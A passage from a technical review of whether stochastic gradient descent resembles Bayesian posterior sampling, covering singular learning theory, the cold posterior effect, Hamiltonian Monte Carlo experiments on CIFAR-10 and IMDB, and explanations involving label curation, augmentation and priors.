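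This is the best evidence that training resembles posterior sampling, but the 913 matching functions are not independent successes. Mingard and colleagues also found that each test image has its own probability of being misclassified, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. Ten ambiguous images can produce 1,024 functions. If each image's probability of being misclassified is the same under SGD and the posterior, then so is the probability of each of the 1,024 functions.

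The agreement also weakened on a harder problem, with 20% of the training labels randomised. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. Training also found the functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at a function that appeared among those draws.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results by the volume of weight space that each function occupies. Training should reach a function with a large volume from many starting points. When volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, these differences outweigh the details of the optimiser. Random labels make the differences smaller, so the details matter more. Even with clean labels, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 with Adam and cross-entropy raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

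The approximations limit what one can conclude about weight decay. These experiments use the distribution of the initial weights as the prior, so they don't test whether an L2 penalty acts as one. The posterior is that of an infinitely wide network. The test sets were small because doubling their size roughly squares the number of training runs needed. Counting can compare only the most probable functions, since neither method produces the others.

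*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) avoids the infinite-width approximation by drawing weights from the prior and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. These networks are exact posterior samples under a likelihood that is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. This method works only for very small training sets. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of initial weights would land close to the behaviour of a trained 31-million-parameter language model with probability one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

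They think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior, but they endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the total prior probability of the weights that lead there. SGD can still have the wrong spread within each region, as in the table above. This would reconcile Mandt and colleagues' result about weights with Mingard and colleagues' result about functions.

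### Minima that are not bowls

The quadratic analysis fails when the loss is exactly flat in some directions, or rises more slowly than a quadratic. Networks have many such degenerate minima because they contain redundant weights. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in such models. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, written $\kappa$ here. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\kappa = d/2$. Degenerate minima have smaller values because more of the nearby weights fit almost as well.

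For a region around weights $w^*$, the posterior probability is approximately proportional to

$$e^{-n\hat L(w^*)}\; n^{-\kappa} .$$

A region can therefore have more posterior mass because it fits better or because it is more degenerate. Suppose one region has $\kappa = 10$, and another has $\kappa = 12$ but a loss 0.01 lower per example. Ignoring constant factors, the more degenerate region has more posterior mass up to about 1,450 examples, and the better-fitting one has more after that.

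This switch happens as data accumulate, not as training proceeds. Cullen and colleagues stress this distinction in their study of grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. The dataset is fixed during training, so the posterior does not change. It can indicate which solution is more probable, but the timing of the transition depends on the optimiser.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive SGD's distribution near degenerate minima. Late in training, weights drift more slowly than ordinary random motion would carry them, and the paper models this as diffusion through a porous material. Where $\kappa$ is roughly constant, the resulting long-run distribution is

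$$p_{\text{SGD}}(w) \propto e^{-\gamma \hat L(w)/\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \xi^{\,2-2\kappa/d_s} .$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the gradient drives the motion, $\xi$ is the length scale over which the motion is averaged, and $d_s$ measures how quickly SGD spreads into new regions. For a log-likelihood loss, this expression is the likelihood at temperature $n\Delta/\gamma$. The temperature varies from region to region with $\kappa$, which is how the theory accounts for SGD reaching some regions more easily than others.

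The formula for SGD contains no prior. To recover the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker undo the tempering and then multiply by an arbitrary prior. Their result therefore concerns the likelihood and does not support reading weight decay as a Gaussian prior.

They tested the correspondence by training many small networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with the share of samples from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the Langevin samples. After correction with $\xi = 0.5$, the shares were nearly identical, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they had chosen $\xi$ by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD runs, so the close match is partly due to tuning.

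The choice of $\xi$ would matter even more in larger networks, where they tested only how the weights move. For an 18-layer image classifier, they report $\kappa = 72$ and $d_s = 0.57$. With those values, lowering $\xi$ from 1 to 0.99 multiplies the temperature by about 12. The theory also assumes that SGD settles down, and it doesn't explicitly cover Adam.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how a noisy learner moves once it has reached zero loss. For example, the loss $w_1^4w_2^2$ is zero wherever $w_1 = 0$ or $w_2 = 0$. It rises quadratically across the line $w_2 = 0$, where $\kappa = 1/2$, and as a fourth power across the line $w_1 = 0$, where $\kappa = 1/4$. Suppose Langevin dynamics starts on the line $w_2 = 0$. The noise repeatedly pushes $w_2$ slightly away from zero, where the loss is lower closer to $w_1 = 0$. On average,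 this pulls the weights towards the point where the lines cross, and the pull strengthens as they approach it. In the limit of weak noise, the weights reach the crossing, move onto the flatter line $w_1 = 0$ and never leave it.

Larsson's analysis suggests the same pattern for any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes around every point. The weights move to increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set until they reach the most degenerate part accessible from their starting point. Weight decay adds a drift along the set towards smaller weights.

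The analysis identifies the limiting motion but doesn't prove that training converges to it, and it excludes ReLU networks, whose losses aren't analytic. It also requires noise of equal strength in every direction, whereas ordinary SGD may have none at these points. If every training example has zero squared error, every batch gradient is zero and SGD stops. The pull towards degenerate solutions in Larsson's analysis comes from equal-strength noise, which Langevin dynamics adds and SGD lacks.

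### The dispute over singular learning theory

Singular learning theory became popular among AI safety researchers partly because it seemed to explain why large networks generalise. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that it doesn't. Highly degenerate solutions may dominate the posterior, but they need not compute simple functions or predict new data well. Whether they do either depends on the prior and on which weights produce which functions, and Skalse thinks the theory abstracts away from both.

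Skalse's example fits a polynomial to a single point. The polynomial has 15 weights, and each coefficient is a product of one to five of them. At every exact fit, at least one of these products is non-zero, so the exact fits form a smooth surface and $\kappa$ is $1/2$ everywhere on it. The calculation therefore doesn't support his claim that the model favours a needlessly complex curve because that curve has the lowest $\kappa$.

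A different model does support his argument. The model is $f(x) = w_1^2w_2 + w_2(x-1)$, trained on one example with input 1 and label 0. Its squared error is $w_1^4w_2^2$, the loss from Larsson's analysis. On the line $w_2 = 0$, the function is zero everywhere. Langevin dynamics ends up at the more degenerate line $w_1 = 0$, where the function's graph is a straight line with an arbitrary slope.

Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's main proponents, accepted in the comments on the post that such models exist. He replied that $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution within a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's simplicity in general. Skalse and Murfet therefore agree on most of the mathematics. To explain generalisation in neural networks, the theory would need a further argument that degenerate solutions in those networks tend to be simple. Both consider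 it plausible that they do.

Their views on SGD differ more. Skalse rejects the common objection that real networks are not Bayesian learners, on the grounds that gradient descent is empirically close to Bayesian sampling. His evidence is work he co-authored with Mingard and others. Murfet thought the gap was probably larger than Skalse did. Another participant argued that understanding why networks sometimes memorise modular addition, instead of learning the general rule, requires separating SGD from sampling. Skalse answered that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so it should turn up occasionally, and asked whether it turns up more often than the posterior predicts.

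Whether SGD samples from the posterior on modular addition still has to be tested by experiment. But the random-label result from Skalse's own group shows that SGD can differ widely from the estimated posterior, so their close match on clean digits doesn't justify substituting one for the other in general.

Proponents have been cautious about this step in their technical work. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) lists the relation between SGD and the posterior among important open problems. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages of SGD training. In the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, a commenter could see why SGD would find broad valleys but not why it would move toward the points where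 valleys cross. Larsson's analysis now gives a mechanism for this under Langevin dynamics, but not under ordinary batch noise.

The theory's approximations may fail even for a perfect Bayesian learner, because they become exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the errors could be exponentially large in the number of weights. In toy experiments, Lakkapragada (2025, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*) recovered some expected scaling laws but found meaningful deviations from others. Researchers can still use $\kappa$ without knowing how SGD samples, because they estimate it by sampling weights around an already trained network, and this only requires the sampler to work locally.

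## Does averaging over the posterior predict better than training one network?

Whether or not SGD samples from the posterior, we can sample from it deliberately and measure how well the averaged predictions do. This tests the version of the Bayesian reading that concerns belief, which implies that the average at $T=1$ should predict held-out labels better than a single network. Two studies ran this test on CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews, with nearly the same two networks. The posterior average predicted worse than an SGD-trained network on both tasks in the 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues, but better on both in the 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues.

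### Sampling with random batches

Wenzel and colleagues used ResNet-20 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and, for the IMDB reviews, a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional filters with a memory that carries information along the text. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Their sampler followed noisy gradients from small batches. In each cycle, the step size started large, to explore quickly, and then fell to zero, to make the simulation more accurate. They kept the weights at the end of each cycle, which gave 27 networks for CIFAR-10, after 1,500 passes through the data, and 7 for IMDB.

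At $T=1$, the posterior average classified 88.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for one SGD network. Predictions improved markedly below $T=1/10$, and even at $T=0.0001$ the average did better than both the $T=1$ average and the SGD network. On IMDB, accuracy at $T=1$ was 82.0%, again worse than SGD, and the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues used the name "cold posterior effect" for this pattern, in which predictions on held-out data are best at some temperature below 1.

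An average at $T=1$ could beat SGD and still improve when cooled, so the cold posterior effect is separate from the comparison with SGD. Colder averages also have an advantage over any single network because they resemble deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random weights. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) points out that a cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as $T$ goes to zero, because all the probability collects at the posterior's peaks. Strictly, only the highest peaks keep any probability in the limit, but a real sampler at a low temperature settles near whichever peak is close. For a very cold average, a deep ensemble is a more informative baseline than one SGD network.

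Poor sampling could also produce a bad result at $T=1$, so Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler. It gives each weight a momentum, and in a correct simulation the momenta follow a known Gaussian distribution whose width depends on the temperature. On CIFAR-10, 2 of the 132 groups of weights fell outside the 99% range, about as many as expected by chance. When they removed the sampler's step-size cycles and its rescaling of each layer's gradients, 51 groups did. They also estimated that averaging over infinitely many samples at $T=1$ would lower the cross-entropy from 0.358 to 0.341, which is still worse than at lower temperatures. The best CIFAR-10 temperature stayed below 1 when they changed the batch size from 32 to 256.

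These checks make a gross sampling error unlikely, but they can't show that the sampler visited all the important regions of the posterior, because momenta can have the right distribution while the weights stay in one small region. On small networks with synthetic data, the sampler's results agreed with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method, but Wenzel and colleagues did not run that method on ResNet-20 or the CNN-LSTM.

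### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape whose height is the negative log-posterior. The ball's momentum $m$ has one component per weight, and its total energy is

$$H(w,m) = -\log p(w \mid D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum from a standard normal distribution.
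2. Simulate the ball's motion for a fixed time in many small steps. Each one changes the momentum by half a step along the downhill slope, moves the weights along the momentum, and then changes the momentum by another half step.
3. Accept the new position $w'$, with momentum $m'$, with probability $\min(1, e^{H(w,m)-H(w',m')})$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and count it again.

A frictionless ball keeps its total energy, so an exact simulation would always pass the third step. Finite time steps introduce errors, and the accept-or-reject rule corrects for them, so in a long enough run the samples follow the posterior exactly. Batch-based samplers skip this correction because it requires the whole dataset.

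The one-weight network shows why the ball should roll for some time. Its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, so the ball swings back and forth around 1.6. After a quarter of a cycle, its position is $1.6 + \sqrt{0.2}\,m$, wherever it began. Since $m$ is a standard normal draw, this position is a fresh sample from the posterior. The quarter cycle takes $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{0.2} = 0.702$ units of time. Izmailov and colleagues used the same formula, with the prior variance in place of the unknown posterior variance. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was also 0.2, and with steps of 0.00001 each iteration took 70,248 steps.

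The steps had to be that small because the average acceptance probability, 72% at that size, fell to 12.5% with steps fifty times larger. Each step also needs the gradient over the full training set, so one CIFAR-10 sample took about an hour on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains (independent runs from different random weights), discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept 240 from each. Producing these 720 networks took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one SGD network.

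### Did the chains converge?

Early samples in a chain still depend on where the chain started. To test whether this dependence had disappeared, Izmailov and colleagues computed $\hat R$, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when every chain covers the same range. With three chains of 240 samples, a value of 1.1 means the chains' averages differ by about 28% of the typical spread within a chain.

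They calculated $\hat R$ for every class probability on the test set. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten classes, so roughly 9,000 of its 100,000 probabilities had an $\hat R$ of 1.1 or higher.

Most individual weights also passed, but some had very large values of $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. Some of this difference may be harmless, because two chains can settle on different orderings of the same hidden units. Two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation, which suggests that a single chain captures most of the variety in predictions.

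Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot rule out a large region of the posterior that every chain missed. Their samples are much better evidence about the posterior than batch-based samples, but they still only approximate it.

### Opposite results at $T=1$

The table gives the accuracy, in percent and averaged over three runs, of the methods Izmailov and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. All the Bayesian methods used $T=1$. The last column gives accuracy on corrupted versions of the test images.

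| Method | Test images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and step-size cycles | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Sampler of Wenzel and colleagues | 87.5 | 73.4 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| One SGD network | 83.4 | 71.0 |

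Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the best log-likelihood on the ordinary test images. On IMDB, with a prior variance of 1/40 and 1,200 samples, it again beat SGD and the deep ensemble on both measures. It did at least as well as the alternatives on most of five small regression problems.

To look for a cold posterior effect, Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on IMDB at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 samples at each. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, and the only gain from colder posteriors was slightly better calibration. They did not repeat this sweep on CIFAR-10. Their results there show that averaging over the $T=1$ posterior can beat SGD, but not that $T=1$ is the best temperature.

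The two studies differed in many ways on CIFAR-10:

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000, randomly flipped and cropped | 40,960, unaltered |
| Normalisation | Over each batch | Separately for each input |
| Hidden units | ReLU | A smooth alternative, Swish |
| Prior variance | 1 | 1/5 |
| Gradients | Batches of 128 | All images |
| Accept-or-reject step | No | Yes |
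| Networks averaged | 27 | 720 |
| Accuracy of the average at $T=1$ | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of one SGD network | 92.2% | 83.4% |

The last two rows show that most of the reversal comes from the SGD baseline. In the later study, the posterior average was 1.4 points more accurate than in the earlier one, while the SGD network was 8.8 points less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues trained their SGD network on the same unaltered images as the sampler, so that both methods used the same data and likelihood. This tests averaging more cleanly but omits the augmentation that practitioners normally use. The most accurate of these four classifiers is still the single SGD network trained with augmentation.

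Augmentation could explain the weaker baseline, but the later study also used 18% fewer images, another kind of normalisation and a different weight decay. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 to augmentation, though these totals alone can't separate the causes.

On IMDB, fewer differences could explain the disagreement, because neither study used augmentation or batch normalisation. The main ones are the sampler, the prior variance (1 compared with 1/40) and the number of networks averaged (7 compared with 1,200). The original result may also be fragile. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' released code with its default settings, the average reached 85.5% at $T=1$, compared with about 82% in the original paper. With the same code, they reproduced the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10.

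### Corrupted images

People often recommend Bayesian averaging for inputs that differ from the training data, where a cautious forecast should help most. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of distortion from CIFAR-10-C, which alters the CIFAR-10 test images with effects such as noise and blur at five strengths.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the least robust method. Its accuracy fell by 18.7 points, from 89.6% to 70.9%, while the SGD network lost 12.4 points and the deep ensemble 11.5. Its accuracy averaged over all corruption strengths matched that of the single SGD network, but the SGD network was more accurate under strong corruption. The samplers that need less compute were robust, and plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics was the most robust method.

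Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results on corrupted images may therefore indicate a poor approximation to the posterior. Their results only partly support this. The sampler from the 2020 study was less robust than plain Langevin dynamics, but its predictions on clean images were no closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The same failure occurs with a small fully connected network on handwritten digits. With strong noise added to the test images, an SGD network classified nearly 60% correctly, compared with about 20% for a single posterior sample. Averaging more than makes up for the poorer fit of individual samples on clean images, but not on noisy ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap with SGD. So even with accurate sampling and no data augmentation, a colder posterior can predict better when the test images differ from the training images.

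This failure reflects a problem with the model more than with averaging itself. Aitchison's 1975 theorem holds for any test input, so if the prior and likelihood were right, the posterior average should have the best expected log score on noisy images too. A likely reason it doesn't is that the data do not constrain some directions in weight space.

The average was better at detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less confident on images from other datasets. In random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more confident on the CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the deep ensemble. A method designed to detect unfamiliar images scored 99%.

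### Larger networks

More recent work has extended sampling to larger networks, but with random batches. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, describe full-batch methods as impractical for large datasets. Their sampler uses the noise from the batches instead of adding noise deliberately. Uneven batch noise would bias the samples, so they rescale the gradients to even it out, but this correction is approximate and leaves some bias. Each chain starts from a trained network.

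On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network of 11 million weights, the sampled average reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. Its average log-probability for the correct label was also better, at −0.260 compared with −0.303. An older batch-based sampler did equally well. With a 22-million-weight vision transformer on a small set of photographs, sampling raised accuracy only from the ensemble's 76.9% to 77.3%, but improved the log-probability from −0.986 to −0.771. Two older samplers were less accurate than the ensemble here but still gave the correct labels higher log-probabilities. Sampling therefore seems to improve the predicted probabilities more reliably than it improves accuracy.

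Much of the benefit of averaging is available without posterior sampling. In *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2026), a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 had an average log-probability of −0.414. A deep ensemble of 32 networks reached −0.282, and drawing 100 samples starting from each of them, for 3,200 networks in total, reached −0.235. The 32-network ensemble therefore achieved about three quarters of the total gain. Stopping the sampler early, with only 43 networks, reached −0.251, which kept two thirds of the gain that full sampling added to the ensemble.

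The pattern is similar outside image classification. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks pretrained to make predictions from whole tables of data. Deep ensembles improved the log-probability by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member on tables within the size range used in pretraining. Averaging over a Gaussian fitted around one solution gained 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains in larger models.

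Whether a study finds a cold posterior effect also depends on how it approximates the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Variational methods that treat the weights as independent showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and performed worst overall. Methods that train several networks and push their weights apart performed about the same at every temperature, and often matched or beat SGD. The study didn't test Monte Carlo samplers, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the two earlier experiments. But it shows that when an approximate method predicts best at a low temperature, this is only weak evidence about the exact posterior.

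### How far the reference results extend

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is mainly useful as a reference for methods that need less computation, and Izmailov and colleagues did not propose it as a practical method. The deep ensemble and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics each predicted the same top class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on about 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 88.8% for variational inference. By this measure, the predictions of deep ensembles are at least as close to the posterior average as those of some standard Bayesian approximations, even though people often describe deep ensembles as non-Bayesian.

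We can also use the reference samples to test, independently of SGD, whether a particular prior and likelihood lead to good predictions. For ResNet-20 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the predictions were good on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones. These results may not hold for deployed networks, which usually differ in the details that separated the two studies. With augmentation, for instance, even accurate sampling at $T=1$ would not give the Bayes posterior for the stated model.

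Checking this directly on large models would take too much computation. Drawing one posterior sample for a CIFAR-10 network required about 70,000 passes through the training data. For a language model pretrained in a single pass, the same number of passes would take roughly as much computation as 70,000 pretraining runs.

Batch-based samplers are practical at larger scales, but there is little theoretical assurance that they reach the right distribution. Convergence proofs usually assume that the gradient of the log-posterior grows no faster than the weights. *From Global to Local*, a benchmark study of these samplers, shows that even a network of stacked linear layers breaks this assumption. With three layers, the squared error is a polynomial of degree six in the weights, so its gradient can grow as their fifth power. The study instead tests samplers near a single minimum, where some geometric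 properties are known exactly. A sampler can pass that test and still give the wrong average over the whole posterior.

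## Why does sharpening the posterior often improve predictions?

Lowering the temperature has one guaranteed effect. Write $U(w) = nL(w)$ for the penalised loss summed over the dataset, so that the cold posterior is proportional to $e^{-U/T}$. Differentiating the average of $U$ with respect to $1/T$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}_T[U] = -\mathrm{Var}_T[U] \le 0,$$

so networks drawn at a lower temperature fit the penalised objective better on average. On held-out data, this helps only if the draws at $T=1$ fit too loosely. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting at $T=1$. The proposed explanations differ over the cause of the underfitting. The likelihood may give each label too little weight, the prior may favour bad functions, or the algorithm may sample from something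 wider than the posterior.

### Labels that several people agreed on

The creator of CIFAR-10 paid students to label candidate images, told them that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and then checked every label. Laurence Aitchison argues that the likelihood should describe this selection process.

In his model, $S$ people label each candidate image independently, each drawing a label from the network's distribution $p(y \mid x,w)$. The image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probabilities of the possible outcomes are

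$$P(\text{all choose } y \mid x,w) = p(y\mid x,w)^S, \qquad P(\text{disagreement} \mid x,w) = 1-\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)^S .$$

The probability of drawing an image $x$ and having all $S$ labellers label it $y$ is $p(x)\,p(y\mid x,w)^S$. Since $p(x)$ doesn't depend on the weights, the likelihood of the surviving images is the usual one raised to the power $S$, which gives a tempered posterior with $T=1/S$.

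With three labellers and two classes, an image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 is kept 97% of the time, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 is kept 28% of the time. An image being kept is therefore evidence that it is clear, even if its label is unknown. Aitchison rejects the simpler option of rescaling the powers $p^S$ to sum to 1 because that would discard this evidence.

The derivation leaves out the discarded images. Each should contribute a factor equal to the probability of disagreement, averaged over all candidate images, but nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the candidates looked like. The missing factors favour less confident networks, because a network that is confident about every image assigns disagreement a low probability. Aitchison therefore expects the best temperature to be only roughly $1/S$.

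His simulations, with functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, support this. When he trained and tested on surviving examples only, the best temperature fell approximately as $1/S$. But when he scored the predictions with the full likelihood, including the ambiguous inputs, the best temperature for $S=4$ stayed around 1. In this model, sharpening helps largely because the test set was selected in the same way as the training set.

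Aitchison also tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He compared 12,500 randomly chosen images with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, keeping the class proportions the same. For each set, he trained an 18-layer network on 2,500 images and tested it on the other 10,000. As the temperature fell, test error and log loss changed by a factor of about 3 on the high-agreement images, but by about 20% on the random ones.

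This is the most direct test of the theory on real data, but high-agreement images are also easier to classify, so the two sets differ in more than their labelling. Both runs also used random rotations as data augmentation. The comparison shows that temperature matters more for clear images, but it doesn't show that this is because several labellers agreed on them.

In a second experiment, Aitchison trained on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the roughly 50 human labels per image from CIFAR-10H, and tested on the original 50,000 training images. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image but far less with all the labels. This result is nearly automatic, because the labellers were unanimous on almost half the images, and for those images 50 identical labels have the same effect on the likelihood as one label at $T=1/50$. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity and replies that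 a Bayesian should condition on every available label. That argument is sound if the labels are independent draws from $p(y\mid x,w)$, but the experiment doesn't test that assumption.

Aitchison also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect weakened and then reversed, and temperatures near 1 did best. He takes this as evidence against a faulty prior on the weights, because label noise should have little effect on such a fault. The result fits his own theory, but it fits equally well with any explanation in which the standard model assumes more label noise than CIFAR-10 has.

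### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the released code of Wenzel and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with and without data augmentation, using two kinds of normalisation. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over each batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Separately for each input | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Over each batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
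| Separately for each input | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling helped when augmentation was on and hurt when it was off, regardless of the normalisation used. Cross-entropy followed the same pattern. Each entry comes from a single chain and the comparison covers only two temperatures, but Fortuin and colleagues also found that the benefit of cooling almost disappeared for ResNet-20 when they turned augmentation off.

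These results suggest that curation doesn't fully explain why sharpening helps. The unaugmented images have the same carefully checked labels as the augmented ones, and Aitchison suggests that the effective $S$ for CIFAR-10 may be above 10. If curation were the full explanation, a temperature of 0.1 should have improved the predictions on unaugmented images, but it made them worse.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022), whose work *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* extends, explain how augmentation leads to underfitting. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely versions $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ of an image. The usual augmented loss averages over them, which gives a log-likelihood of

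$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y\mid x^{(k)},w) = \log\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y\mid x^{(k)},w)^{1/K}.$$

Each version counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. If the network gave every version the same prediction, these fractions would add up to one full observation. But a flexible network can give the versions different predictions, and the evidence about each one is then weak. At $T=1/K$, every version counts as a full observation.

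This explains why cooling improves the standard augmented loss, but it doesn't make $1/K$ the correct temperature, because the $K$ versions share one human label. Nabarro and colleagues instead used likelihoods that average over the versions before taking the logarithm, and the cold posterior effect remained. So augmentation can't cause the effect merely by making the likelihood improper.

### Expecting too much noise in the labels

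Adlam and colleagues argue that the usual priors overestimate how often two people would label the same image differently. They illustrate the effect of assuming the wrong noise level with Gaussian process regression, where they can calculate the posterior exactly. They drew a function from a known prior and took 100 observations of it, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When they gave the model the correct noise level, predictions were best at $T=1$. When they set the model's noise standard deviation to 1, the best temperature was below 1, and when they set it to 0.01, the best temperature was above 1.

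The effect also appears in classification with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. When trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, this model had better accuracy and log-likelihood at temperatures below 1. The experiment sampled functions directly, without stochastic gradients or a finite network, which suggests that the effect can come from the model itself.

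In their two-class example with a prior variance of 1,000, cooling to $T=0.01$ lowers the probability of two conflicting labels from 2% to about 0.4%, which is closer to what most people believe about clear photographs. They don't claim that this makes the cold posterior an exact Bayesian posterior for classification.

### Is tempering a change of likelihood?

When the noise is Gaussian, raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ only changes the likelihood's noise variance, multiplying it by $T$. A cold posterior also multiplies the prior variance by $T$, so Adlam and colleagues find that in Gaussian process regression the mean prediction stays the same and the predictive variance is multiplied by $T$.

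The equivalence extends to predictions only if they also use the smaller noise variance. Cooling the posterior while keeping the original noise variance means training with one model and predicting with another. In the one-weight network from earlier, the posterior at $T=1/4$ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.05. Keeping the original noise variance of 1 gives a predictive variance of 1.05, but if the noise variance is really $1/4$, the predictive variance should be 0.30.

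Wenzel and colleagues objected to Wilson and Izmailov's view of tempering because a tempered softmax no longer sums to 1 over the classes. The objection is correct for a classifier whose only possible outcomes are its classes, but Wilson and Izmailov are right about Gaussian regression.

Curation can explain the extra label in the earlier example. At $T=1/2$, tempering a prediction of 0.9 left a probability of 0.18 for a label that, according to Wenzel and colleagues, never occurs. In Aitchison's model with two labellers, 0.18 is also the probability that they disagree. If the dataset's makers discarded images on which labellers disagreed, the extra outcome did occur but was not recorded. The tempered softmax is then part of a genuine likelihood, although a full Bayesian treatment would still need the terms for the discarded images.

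### Putting the confidence in the prior

One can also keep the ordinary softmax likelihood and express the belief in clean labels through the prior. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a Dirichlet prior on the predicted probabilities $p_k$ for each training image, with density proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha-1}$. Values of $\alpha$ below 1 favour predictions close to 0 or 1, but the density then grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and its integral over the weights is infinite.

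Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by approximating the product of the prior and the likelihood, and their approximation performed about as well as a cold posterior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* separates the approximation into a valid prior and a quadratic likelihood and finds that neither alone matches the cold posterior's accuracy, so the prior by itself doesn't explain the approximation's good performance.

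The paper's solution is to clip the prior so that it no longer favors making a probability smaller once its logarithm falls below a floor, such as −10. At $T=1$ on augmented CIFAR-10, strengthening this clipped prior raised the training accuracy of individual ResNet-20 samples from 88% to 99%. The test accuracy of their averaged predictions rose from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as a cold posterior's. The low training accuracy under the ordinary prior is direct evidence of underfitting.

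These samples may not represent the new posterior. For $\alpha$ below 0.8, sampling from random initial weights collapsed to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The successful runs with stronger priors started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. On a plane through three trained networks, the posterior density was highest at a network with only 10% training accuracy. High density at one point doesn't mean the surrounding region has much probability, but the good results may be partly due to the starting point.

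A second prior in the paper comes closer to a cold likelihood. Splitting the cold likelihood of the observed label $y$ gives

$$p_y^{1/T} = p_y\cdot p_y^{1/T-1},$$

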